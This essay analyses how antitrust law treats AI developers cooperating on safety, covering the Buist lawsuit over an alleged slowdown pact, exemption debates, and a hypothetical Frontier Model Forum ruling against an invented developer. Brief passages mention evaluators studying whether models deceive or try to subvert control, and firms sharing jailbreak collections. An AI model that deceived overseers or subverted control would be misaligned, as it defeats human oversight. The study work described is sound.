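On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They claim in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

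The subscribers say they would get less for their money if the models improved more slowly than they would under competition. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies restrain themselves collectively without waiting for anyone's permission. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies control its safety.

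*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that all the plaintiffs' evidence comes from press reports and the executives' public statements. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In this account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane confirmed the agreement. The complaint also presents Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign that OpenAI meant to go ahead anyway.

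Executives who want their companies to obey the law may give future plaintiffs evidence by openly asking whether something is legal. But discussing it privately instead would look worse if the emails became public.

The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and its claim does not depend on that. If the four companies did agree to slow down, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for them to defend the agreement by arguing that faster progress was dangerous, even if they sincerely believed it.

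Whether they agreed to anything is less clear. Section 1 does not forbid competitors from reaching the same opinion, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a plaintiff has had to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. A company can support a proposal in public without promising to hold back a model. Altman's statement that OpenAI could start without an exemption could equally refer to a slowdown or to shared safety tests. Lehane confirmed that three of the companies had been talking, which is more than most plaintiffs have at this stage, but he said the subject was safety. He did not include SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems weaker.

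The companies can also argue that much of what they said was addressed to the government. The complaint traces the plan to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The same statement called on the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Noerr immunity protects a request like that, but it would not protect a private agreement to start slowing down before the government answered.

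Harm may be the hardest thing for the subscribers to prove. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an analysis by the AI model ChatGPT-5.6 that calls this the weakest part of the case. To win damages, the subscribers must show that they lost money, but the complaint came less than a week after the essay. They would have to say how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement and what the difference was worth to a monthly subscriber. An injunction is easier to win because a plaintiff can get one against a threatened loss.

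The case still appears to be at an early stage, with no decision on whether it can go forward. If a judge lets it continue, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages, which would show what the companies had agreed to do much better than their public statements do.

### An exemption, guidance or neither

Before *Buist* began, Just Security had argued for a statute on the grounds that federal agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, and the case strengthens that argument. The 2026 bill would not have stopped the subscribers from suing either, but it would have given the companies a possible defence if they had notified the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and could prove their purpose.

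Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) nevertheless opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but would benefit from agency guidance. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a plan. One worried that Congress would write a single rule for every situation and get it wrong. Another noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute.

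The Chamber did not attach names to the answers, so readers cannot tell whether any of the experts work for AI companies or their competitors. Some of the arguments are good. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that if agencies began to excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon be asked to do the same for other worthy aims. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". ASME's fuel cutoff letter is a fair example.

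Agency guidance can also be too slow. According to Just Security, business review letters and FTC advisory opinions often take months, while a researcher who finds a way to make several companies' models help with a weapon may need to call a competitor that afternoon. This is a strong argument for clear rules about warnings but a weaker one for exempting pauses, since companies that want to delay a model for three months usually have time to consult a lawyer.

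At Georgetown University on 15 September, Ferguson said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson also said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

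This is consistent with what Ferguson wrote in 2024. Guidance explains how an agency will enforce the law, while an exemption changes the law for the companies that get it. His objection is strongest where the largest developers would write rules for smaller ones to follow. It applies less to the July bill, because the bill imposes no new regulations and small developers could use its protection too.

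Attorney General Todd Blanche said he did not want to prejudge an antitrust exemption before consulting the rest of the administration. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history work together free of the antitrust laws, because they could then collude and stifle competition.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name" and accused the biggest companies of using fear so that they could write the rules for everyone. Gomez has a commercial interest in opposing them, just as they have one in being allowed to cooperate. The old cases suggest taking his complaint seriously despite that interest, because Carlon also had a commercial interest when the steel companies kept its plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

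Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They would let the safety talks continue, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington has "real leadership". Like OpenAI, they think the talks can go ahead under existing law. But they distrust the companies' reasons for seeking an exemption, while OpenAI says only that it need not wait.

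### Sharing, pausing and judging

Much of this dispute is about two kinds of cooperation, sharing information and pausing. Few people in the dispute object in principle to sharing information, such as warnings about a flaw or signs that someone is distilling a model. Just Security presumes that some of this sharing is already lawful, though the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that its members are cautious even about discussing distillation. Pausing is far legally riskier, and Ferguson's remarks, the *Buist* complaint and the most controversial part of the bill all deal with it.

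Judging a competitor has received much less attention. The July bill protects information, assistance and coordinated delays. It might well cover developers sharing test results that show one company's model could help build a weapon. Whether it would cover a vote declaring that the company had broken its safety framework is less clear, and expelling the company or agreeing not to deal with it would be even harder to fit into those categories. If the other developers told the company to delay the model and it agreed, they might call this a coordinated delay, but they would then have to prove that they had acted exclusively for safety even though they stood to gain from the delay.

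A few contributions to the debate are relevant to judging competitors' conduct. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". One of the Chamber's experts thought that a standard-setting organisation might deal with the safety problem under existing law. ICLE's request for rule-of-reason treatment would also help such an organisation. But none of these comments explains who would decide that a developer had broken a standard or what would happen next.

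The developers who went to the White House on 29 September chose a way to check compliance that does not require them to judge one another. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signers included representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Under the voluntary accord, each company's outside auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, so a company that receives a bad report has little reason to suspect a competitor of arranging it.

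The accord has the opposite weakness, because a board has reasons to be lenient with its own company. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and says Congress should legislate. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and the accord left open the possibility that its steps would later become law.

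## How the law of late 2026 would treat a ruling by the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum could judge its members' conduct, although the White House accord does not require developers to judge one another. No court has considered such a case. Based on older decisions, how a court would treat some sanctions is fairly clear, but how it would treat others is much less certain.

### Larkin skips a test

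Larkin is an invented AI developer that belongs to the Forum. It promises in its safety framework that before it releases "any new model" it will test whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In March it releases Larkin 5 without running the test. Suppose the Forum had a conduct panel of five safety specialists, each on loan from a different member that competes with Larkin. The panel finds that Larkin broke its promise. Larkin replies that Larkin 5 is not a new model because it is only an update of Larkin 4, which passed the test.

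The Forum could tell Larkin privately what the panel thinks, or publish the finding. It could expel Larkin, which would then stop receiving the threat warnings that members share. The other members could agree to stop selling Larkin cloud computing and other services. Or the panel could order Larkin to withdraw the model until it has run the test.

Larkin could easily prove an agreement in most of these situations. Employees of five competitors voted on the finding, and the members oversee the Forum through their representatives, which is the kind of joint control that concerned the Supreme Court in *American Needle*.

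Market power would be harder for Larkin to prove. Larkin would argue for a narrow market containing only the most capable models, where the Forum's members probably make most of the sales. The members would argue that the market also includes cheaper models and models that anyone can download. A court would look for evidence of what customers do when a leading model's price rises or the model becomes unavailable, but there may not be much because the industry changes every few months. Larkin would probably persuade the court that there is a separate market for customers who need the best model available.

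### A letter, an announcement and an expulsion

A private letter carries little antitrust risk. Larkin is free to ignore it and no customer hears about it, so under *Schachar* it is hardly a restraint. The panel could still create antitrust risk while preparing the letter. To decide whether Larkin 5 was new, it might ask how Larkin trained the model and when the next one is due. Felstead warns that competitors who exchange projected release dates or see one another's unreleased models may compete less hard, even without a formal agreement. The panel should therefore ask for the test records and little else, and its members should not discuss the file with colleagues who plan products.

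If Larkin withdraws the model because its own lawyers think the panel is right, it has acted alone. But if it writes back to the panel promising to withdraw the model, a customer could call the two letters an agreement to restrict output. The subscribers in *Buist* make a similar argument about the executives' public statements, and the court does not seem to have ruled on it yet.

Publishing the finding could lead several hospitals and banks to cancel their contracts with Larkin. If the finding is correct, Larkin would still have a weak case. Customers cannot see whether a developer ran a test, and American courts recognise that helping them choose by telling them benefits competition. The Forum also would not have told anyone to stop buying. But in *Schachar* Judge Easterbrook relied partly on the thousands of other eye doctors who could treat patients, and only a few companies make the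 most capable models. A court might therefore examine the Forum more closely than the Seventh Circuit examined the ophthalmologists.

Now suppose the finding is false. An appendix to Larkin's framework defines a new model as one trained from scratch, which Larkin 5 was not. The panel knew about the appendix and left it out, and salespeople at the other companies sent the finding to Larkin's customers. This is close to *Hydrolevel*, where a competitor's executive and a subcommittee chairman interpreted a safety code so that a rival's product seemed to fail it. The Forum could be liable even if its staff had never heard of the appendix, because customers would have believed the panel spoke for the Forum. Noerr immunity would not protect the Forum, since the panel was addressing customers and made the decision itself.

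The law is less clear on honest mistakes. The Supreme Court remarked in *Hydrolevel* that nobody had asked it to condemn a good-faith interpretation. The panel would probably win if it had read the whole framework, let Larkin respond and published the response next to the finding. If it had carelessly missed the appendix, the result would be uncertain, because the Court has never settled how careless a ruling must be to break the law.

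A finding can also be literally true but misleading. For example, Larkin might have skipped its own test when a government laboratory had already run a harder one on the same model. If the panel mentioned only the skipped test, a jury might reasonably wonder why it left out the laboratory's test.

Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the per se rule would apply to an expulsion if the Forum had market power or exclusive access to something Larkin needed to compete, most likely the shared warnings about threats. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so an outsider can't easily tell what an expelled member would lose. If Larkin could get the same warnings from the government or independent researchers, a court would probably use the rule of reason. If members learned about a new way of extracting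 weapons instructions weeks before Larkin did, Larkin's customers would have good reason to leave, and the Forum would face greater legal risk.

Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds security flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable and share what they learned. Singh argues that competitors left outside would be slower to secure their products, and that excluding them could count as a concerted refusal to deal. The argument seems stronger against the Forum in Larkin's case because its members would be expelling a competitor by a joint decision, whereas Anthropic can normally decide for itself who may use an unreleased model.

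The Forum would also find it awkward to defend the expulsion as a safety measure. A developer that skips tests probably needs the warnings more than others do, and its users would be less safe without them. The Forum could take away Larkin's vote and committee seats but keep sending the warnings. It would have a better reason to stop sending them if Larkin had leaked earlier warnings. *Northwest* does not require a hearing, but a hearing would help show that the members were not simply getting rid of a competitor.

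### Cloud services and a delayed release

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power as well as developing AI. If the Forum's members agreed to stop supplying Larkin, it might struggle to run its models at all. The agreement would have the features that the Court listed in *Northwest*: the members would be cutting off something Larkin needs, they would probably dominate the market, and they could hardly claim that denying Larkin computing power made AI cheaper or better for customers. A court would probably apply the per se rule, and even a correct finding by the panel would then be no defence.

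Each cloud company could still end its contract with Larkin if Larkin had broken the terms, but it would have to decide alone. Three cancellations in the week after a Forum meeting would look like an agreement.

An order to withdraw Larkin 5 raises the problem of output restrictions. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, which is the closest existing proposal. Felstead's longer paper sets out its steps:

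1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

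Alaga and Schuett described several versions, and the antitrust risk depends on who has promised what to whom. Felstead sees little risk if developers pause under public pressure without promising anything, and none if a law requires them to pause. A contract among the developers is far riskier, because a court could treat it as a plain agreement to restrict output. In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another developer's has failed. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct contract, but points out that one company's failure would still keep another company's product off the market.

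The Forum's order would be closer to the direct contract, assuming that members had agreed to obey the panel when they joined. Under the scheme, competitors pause as well, so none of them gains much from a bad result. The Forum's order stops only Larkin from selling, so the public loses fewer products, but the five companies whose employees gave the order can take Larkin's customers, which gives the judges a stronger reason to rule against it.

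The Forum might still avoid the per se rule. According to Felstead, courts sometimes decline to apply it when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when competitors have to agree on some restraints for the product to exist. The second exception suits sports teams, which cannot play without common rules, but Larkin can sell a model without the Forum's permission, so the Forum's better argument is that courts have little experience with such an arrangement. That argument would only allow the Forum to offer its reasons, which must concern competition after *Professional Engineers*.

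Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a test, because the worst dangers of AI would fall largely on people who never bought or sold it. Harm to those people is a good reason for Congress to write a special rule, but it does not fit easily into a legal test that counts only effects on competition. The Forum might do better to argue more narrowly that customers value models they can trust and that a short delay for a promised test protects that trust. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this argument. A two-week order to run one named test would have a better chance than an order to wait until the panel was satisfied.

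Stronger enforcement also makes the agreement easier to prove. As Felstead notes, a pause works better if the companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors, but each of these steps is also evidence of an agreement among competitors.

### Larkin's own promise

The Forum would point out that it had made no rule. Larkin wrote its framework by itself, and the other members wrote different ones. Holding each company to a promise it chose freely might not seem to restrain anyone.

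Petrol stations can each post tomorrow's price independently. But if they create a committee to fine any station that departs from its posted price, they have agreed to limit price competition, even though each chose its own figure. The Forum's panel would enforce safety promises in a similar way. Without the panel, Larkin could drop the virus test and answer only to its customers, the press and perhaps a regulator. The panel would make Larkin and its competitors answer to each other as well. Each would give up some freedom to cut tests short because the others do too.

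That is probably enough for an agreement. The shared auditor example supports this, since the developers there also sign separate contracts. But an agreement can still be reasonable. A virus test might delay a model by a few weeks, and a company that advertises a test it never ran is misleading people, so a court could see the panel as making competition more honest.

The legal treatment of the ruling would depend largely on whether Larkin could amend its framework on its own. If it can do so by publishing a notice before a release, the panel is enforcing only what Larkin currently tells the public. If an amendment needs the Forum's approval, or if the members have agreed that nobody will weaken a framework, the separate promises have become a common minimum. What Larkin promised also matters, because a promise to run a test restricts output much less than a promise to withhold any model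 that reaches a certain level of ability.

Because Larkin made the promise itself, the Forum could therefore more easily defend a published finding. The promise would barely help it defend an agreement to cut off Larkin's cloud services, because Larkin never promised to go without them.

### The same responses under Article 101

European lawyers would spend less time on whether there was an agreement. Because the Forum's members are companies, a finding by its panel would very probably be a decision by an association of undertakings. Even a recommendation can count if enough members follow it, as in the Belgian water suppliers' case. Larkin and its competitors sell throughout the EU, so an effect on trade between member states would be easy to show. The main dispute would be whether the response restricts competition by object or by effect.

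| Response | Probable treatment | What the Forum could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter | No restriction, unless the panel collects release plans or other sensitive information | Larkin was free to ignore it |
| Published finding | A restriction by effect at most, if the finding is fair | It was accurate, and customers could decide for themselves |
| Expulsion | By effect, or by object if members can expel competitors as they please | The penalty was proportionate and the criteria were clear |
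| Withheld services | By object | The Article 101(3) exemption only |
| Order to delay release | Probably by object | The Article 101(3) exemption, or that a short delay for one test is not harmful by nature |

The *Wouters* test could help the Forum defend a published finding or an expulsion, if the test applies to the Forum. The Court of Justice has applied it to lawyers, accountants and sports bodies, and a club of technology companies may be too different from these. If the test did apply, the Forum could argue openly that it wanted to protect the public from a virus. It would have to show that Larkin could have known what "new model" meant, and that the penalty was no harsher than necessary. Suspending Larkin until it ran the test would be easier to defend than expelling it permanently.

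An order to delay would be hard to justify under the exemption in Article 101(3). The Forum would have to prove that consumers received a fair share of the benefit, but many of the people protected from a virus would not be Larkin's customers. It would also have to prove that the order was indispensable. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already sets testing, risk-reduction and reporting requirements for developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk. Larkin could argue that its competitors did not need to order a delay because a public authority was already responsible for the problem. The Italian hauliers lost with an argument like the Forum's because ordinary road safety rules protected the public with less harm to competition.

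### What a false finding could cost

Suppose the panel deliberately left out the appendix, and Larkin proves that it lost $200 million in contracts as a result. An American court would triple this to $600 million and add Larkin's legal fees. If all five companies and the Forum took part in the violation, each would be liable for the full $600 million until Larkin had collected that amount. Larkin would naturally pursue the companies rather than the Forum, which is a small non-profit.

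A company that paid all the damages could not make the others reimburse it. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981). A construction company had accused Texas Industries, which sold ready-mix concrete in New Orleans, of fixing prices with competitors that the complaint did not name. Texas Industries learned who they were and tried to make them share any damages.

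The justices unanimously refused, finding no sign that Congress had wanted to lighten the penalty for companies that broke antitrust law together, and left any change to Congress. Opponents of sharing had argued that the risk of paying for everyone would deter companies from joining a conspiracy, which they compared to Russian roulette. The Court also noted that severe penalties might discourage legitimate agreements, but did not try to decide which concern mattered more.

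Settlements can leave the last company worse off. If four of the five companies settle for $20 million each, courts ordinarily treble the loss before subtracting the $80 million, so the fifth company and the Forum would still face $520 million. A company could run this risk by lending the panel one employee for a few days, if that employee helped rig the result.

If the finding was correct, Larkin would probably recover nothing, even if it lost the same $200 million, because its customers left after learning something true. But a correct finding would not make a cloud boycott lawful, so if the boycott caused the loss, the companies could still owe $600 million.

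Customers could also sue over an order to delay Larkin 5. If 10 million subscribers proved that the delay had cost each of them $2 a month for three months, their loss would be $60 million, or $180 million after trebling. They might sue Larkin too if it had agreed to the order.

If the Forum qualified under the 2004 Act for standards bodies and had filed a notice, Larkin could recover only its actual damages of $200 million from the Forum, plus interest and costs. A club that made its rules without outsiders probably would not qualify, and the five companies would face treble damages either way. The related law on joint research could cover a shared laboratory for virus tests, but not an order to withdraw Larkin 5. Felstead points out that the joint-research law guarantees companies rule-of-reason treatment only when they are making or carrying out a contract for a joint venture. Felstead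 proposes amending it to allow pauses tied to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review.

In Europe, Larkin would recover only its $200 million and interest, but the Commission's fine could be larger than that. If the members active on the market had a combined turnover of €1 trillion, the maximum fine would be €100 billion, though the actual one would surely be much lower.

### A different panel and clearer rules

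The simplest way for the Forum to reduce the risk would be to replace the five specialists with people who have no stake in any developer. Larkin would then find it much harder to argue that its competitors had arranged the result. Larkin could still call the panel a joint project of the members, who created and paid for it. The Forum's board should therefore have no power to change a finding or dismiss a panelist for reaching one.

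Suitable judges may be scarce. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. A judge with friends at Larkin might be too lenient, and one with friends at a competitor might be too harsh. Antitrust law mostly addresses excessive harshness, but the public has reason to worry about excessive leniency as well.

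Having a disinterested panel write the finding would do little to protect a cloud boycott from an antitrust challenge, because the five companies would still be deciding together not to supply Larkin.

Published criteria and an appeal would also help, especially in Europe. The Forum could define a "new model" before any dispute arose, apply the same definition to everyone and accept an equivalent test by a competent laboratory. The Court of Justice objected to the skating federation's rules partly because they gave it so much discretion to turn competitors away. In the United States, the same precautions would be useful evidence that the panel had acted honestly. But a common definition would weaken the Forum's claim that it was only enforcing Larkin's own promise, because clearer and more uniform criteria would look more like an industry rule. For a published finding, that drawback seems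 acceptable, since a vague standard would be easier to abuse.

### Sending the case to the government

The Forum could also collect the evidence, send it to a public authority and stop there. In the United States, Noerr immunity would protect this referral even if the members hoped to hurt Larkin, provided they really wanted the government to act. The FTC could be a suitable recipient because it enforces a law against deceptive practices as well as unfair competition. It would have to decide whether Larkin's framework had misled customers, which might depend on how Larkin had advertised it. The case would be simpler if a state or federal law required the test.

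The immunity would not protect a private agreement to withhold services while the FTC was investigating. It might not protect a campaign aimed mainly at Larkin's customers either. But if the government ordered the delay under a valid law, the companies' antitrust problem would largely disappear, because they would be obeying the government rather than one another.

The Justice Department could also review the Forum's plan before the Forum judged anyone. In a business review, the Department can answer that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the last answer may explain why developers had not requested a review by 2025. The process can be slow, but Singh notes that the Department expedited several letters during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. Even a favourable letter would not stop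 Larkin from suing.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and Felstead says it may give them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out those agreements. An agreement to delay models that could help make weapons might qualify, but one that enforced every promise in Larkin's framework would be harder to connect to national defence.

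### Hiring an outside assessor

Larkin could instead sign its own contract with an assessor that does not compete with it. In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Part of their job would be to check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, as the Forum's panel would check Larkin's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR may publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration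 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and explain how the redactions affected them.

OpenAI gave its assessors narrower assignments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review some of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the participants and decides on requests for more access. It does not pay Transluce but covers computing costs. It may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the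 OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

Apollo Research has a longer assignment, in which six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert attempts to control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

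Contracts like these carry little antitrust risk. If Larkin hired an assessor, its competitors would have no vote on the result, and the assessor would not gain Larkin's customers by ruling against it. The redactions also help somewhat, because a competitor that never sees Larkin's training methods cannot copy them or use them to coordinate. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

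Several developers can use the same assessor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot. The antitrust risk would rise if developers signed with METR on the understanding that all of them would accept the same restrictions, or if each promised to pause when another failed a test. A court could then treat the separate contracts as one agreement among competitors. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would give the companies at least an argument that the rule of reason applies.

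An assessor can help only if its contract covers the right question. Larkin's contract could let the assessor check every promise in the framework and publish any breach, or limit the work to a few models for six weeks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Larkin could likewise end its assessor's contract after an unwelcome report, though customers might notice.

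Customers could judge the contracts better if they knew the terms. Transluce plans to report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, Larkin's customers could compare its contract to those of its competitors, and the developers would not have to agree on common terms.

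## Whether antitrust explains why the Frontier Model Forum issues no rulings

The Forum could send a member a private letter, or ask people with no stake in any developer to check whether the member had kept to its safety framework. Either would carry little antitrust risk, but there is no public sign that the Forum has tried them. If fear of liability were its main reason for not judging members, it might at least have started with the safest options. But company lawyers do not always separate low-risk actions from high-risk ones, and the Forum's director has told Congress that antitrust law limits even what its members discuss.

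### What the members set up

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, did not propose that the Forum investigate members or decide whether members had kept their promises. There was little to enforce then, because Anthropic did not publish the first safety framework until that September.

The current list of tasks in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* does not include this either. The Forum's *Publications* page covers its work up to the end of July 2026, including 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as dangerous biological capabilities, the security of AI agents and assessments by outsiders. None of the titles suggests a finding about a particular member.

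The Forum's members control it and pay for it. According to its tax form for the year that ended in June 2024, republished on the website Siviq, each voting member could appoint one director. Membership dues brought in $2 million, and all other income came to about $1,100. The Forum hired its executive director in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024.

By the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum had six directors, one from each member, and its revenue had risen to $3 million a year. Most of the directors worked on policy. OpenAI's director, for example, was the company's head of national security policy.

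When asked on the tax form how it makes its governing documents public, the Forum answered that it had spent the year developing them and had put information about its governance and membership on its website. It does not seem to have published its by-laws, so outsiders can't rule out that they include a power to investigate or expel members. There is no public sign that the Forum has used any such power.

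### The Forum already judges applicants

The Frontier Model Forum does look at a company's safety record when it applies to join. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of its models and disclose how it evaluates and limits them. It must show that it has safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside safety research. It must also commit to participate in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

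Someone has to decide whether an applicant's evidence is good enough. Suppose that Larkin, the invented developer that skipped its virus test, had applied with a review process that had never delayed anything. The Forum would have had to judge whether that process could stop a release, and admitting Larkin would have been a ruling in its favour.

The Forum does not say publicly whether it rechecks members after they join. A yearly check against the criteria for joining would be an obvious next step, and the antitrust risk would not be entirely new. Rejecting an applicant can also exclude a competitor from the Forum's information sharing, which has been open only to members. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller developers are outside the Forum, though it does not say whether any of them applied.

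The members therefore accepted some legal risk when they made a safety record a condition of entry. This is evidence against the idea that antitrust law rules out any judgment of a developer's conduct. But refusing an outsider is easier to defend than expelling a member that has come to depend on the Forum's warnings, so a cautious lawyer might allow refusals but advise against expulsions.

### What Meserole told Congress

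The best evidence for the antitrust explanation is the sworn testimony that Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Hendrix's (2026) transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, records Representative Vince Fong asking what the United States should do to avoid depending on Chinese models. Meserole replied that foreign developers used to match American models after about 12 to 18 months but now needed only about four to six. He thought distillation of American models contributed to the change.

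Many companies hold the information needed to counter distillation. Meserole said the Forum had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation. The members had not discussed how to counter it.

Two months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The two accounts are compatible, because companies can help one another recognise a suspicious customer without agreeing on what to do next. An agreement to close that customer's accounts would come close to a group boycott, and a court might treat an agreement to limit who could buy access to their models as an output restriction.

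Antitrust law therefore clearly affects what the Forum does. If its members hesitate to discuss joint action against foreign companies that copy their models, they would presumably hesitate to act jointly against one another. This is a good argument for the antitrust explanation, and I expect any lawyer advising the Forum would make it.

But the members want different things in the two cases. Distillation takes customers from them, so they have a strong reason to stop it, and antitrust law is a plausible explanation when they hold back. There is no comparable sign that they want the Forum to judge them, and antitrust law explains the lack of rulings only if the Forum would otherwise have issued some.

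In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He did not mention rulings. Companies that want an exemption have a reason to stress their legal fears, and Hanley and Rao distrust them for it. But Meserole said he was not advocating particular policies, and he testified three months before Amodei asked for a waiver.

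### Cautious lawyers and a narrow agreement

The Frontier Model Forum had already spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what information members could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The resulting agreement of March 2025, the Forum's main joint project, is voluntary and covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

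By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes a system meant to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with other leading developers.

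The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of shared information. For example, a member may use a warning to improve its safeguards or to look for the same weakness in its own systems. The list does not include checking whether another member has kept its promises.

An antitrust lawyer would approve of these limits, but the Forum also gives practical reasons for them. It says a narrow agreement gets useful warnings to the engineers who can act on them, without burying those warnings among less important ones. It adds that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability".

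Even without antitrust law, the Forum would have a reason to keep judging members separate from sharing safety information, because members fear being punished for what they disclose. Suppose a member warned the others that its model had helped a tester plan a virus, and the Forum used the warning to expel it. The next developer with a similar problem would probably keep quiet. The Forum could give the two jobs to separate staff, but members would still have to trust the two groups not to pass information to each other.

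The Forum spent $202,278 on legal fees in its first year, about a fifth of its total spending. The tax form does not show how much of the legal advice concerned antitrust, and a new organisation needs lawyers for many things.

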